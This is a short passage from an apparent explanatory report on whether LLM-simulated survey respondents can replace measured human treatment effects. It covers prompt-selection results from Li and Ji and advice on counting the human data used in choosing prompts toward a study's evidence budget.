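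Data on untreated people cannot replace measured effects. Li and Ji used 5,093 people from the control group to choose between ways of prompting the models. Showing a model the answers of similar people gave the closest match to individual answers, but it made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. Claude 3 Haiku's error for action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points. A prompt based on a psychological theory reduced the errors in eight of nine cases, but comparisons with the control group's answers did not consistently favour it.

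Choosing a prompt by its performance on real experiments also uses up evidence. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) advises researchers to count any human data used for such choices toward the total data budget. If the council tries ten prompts on its four trials and keeps the best, it has no trials left to test that prompt.
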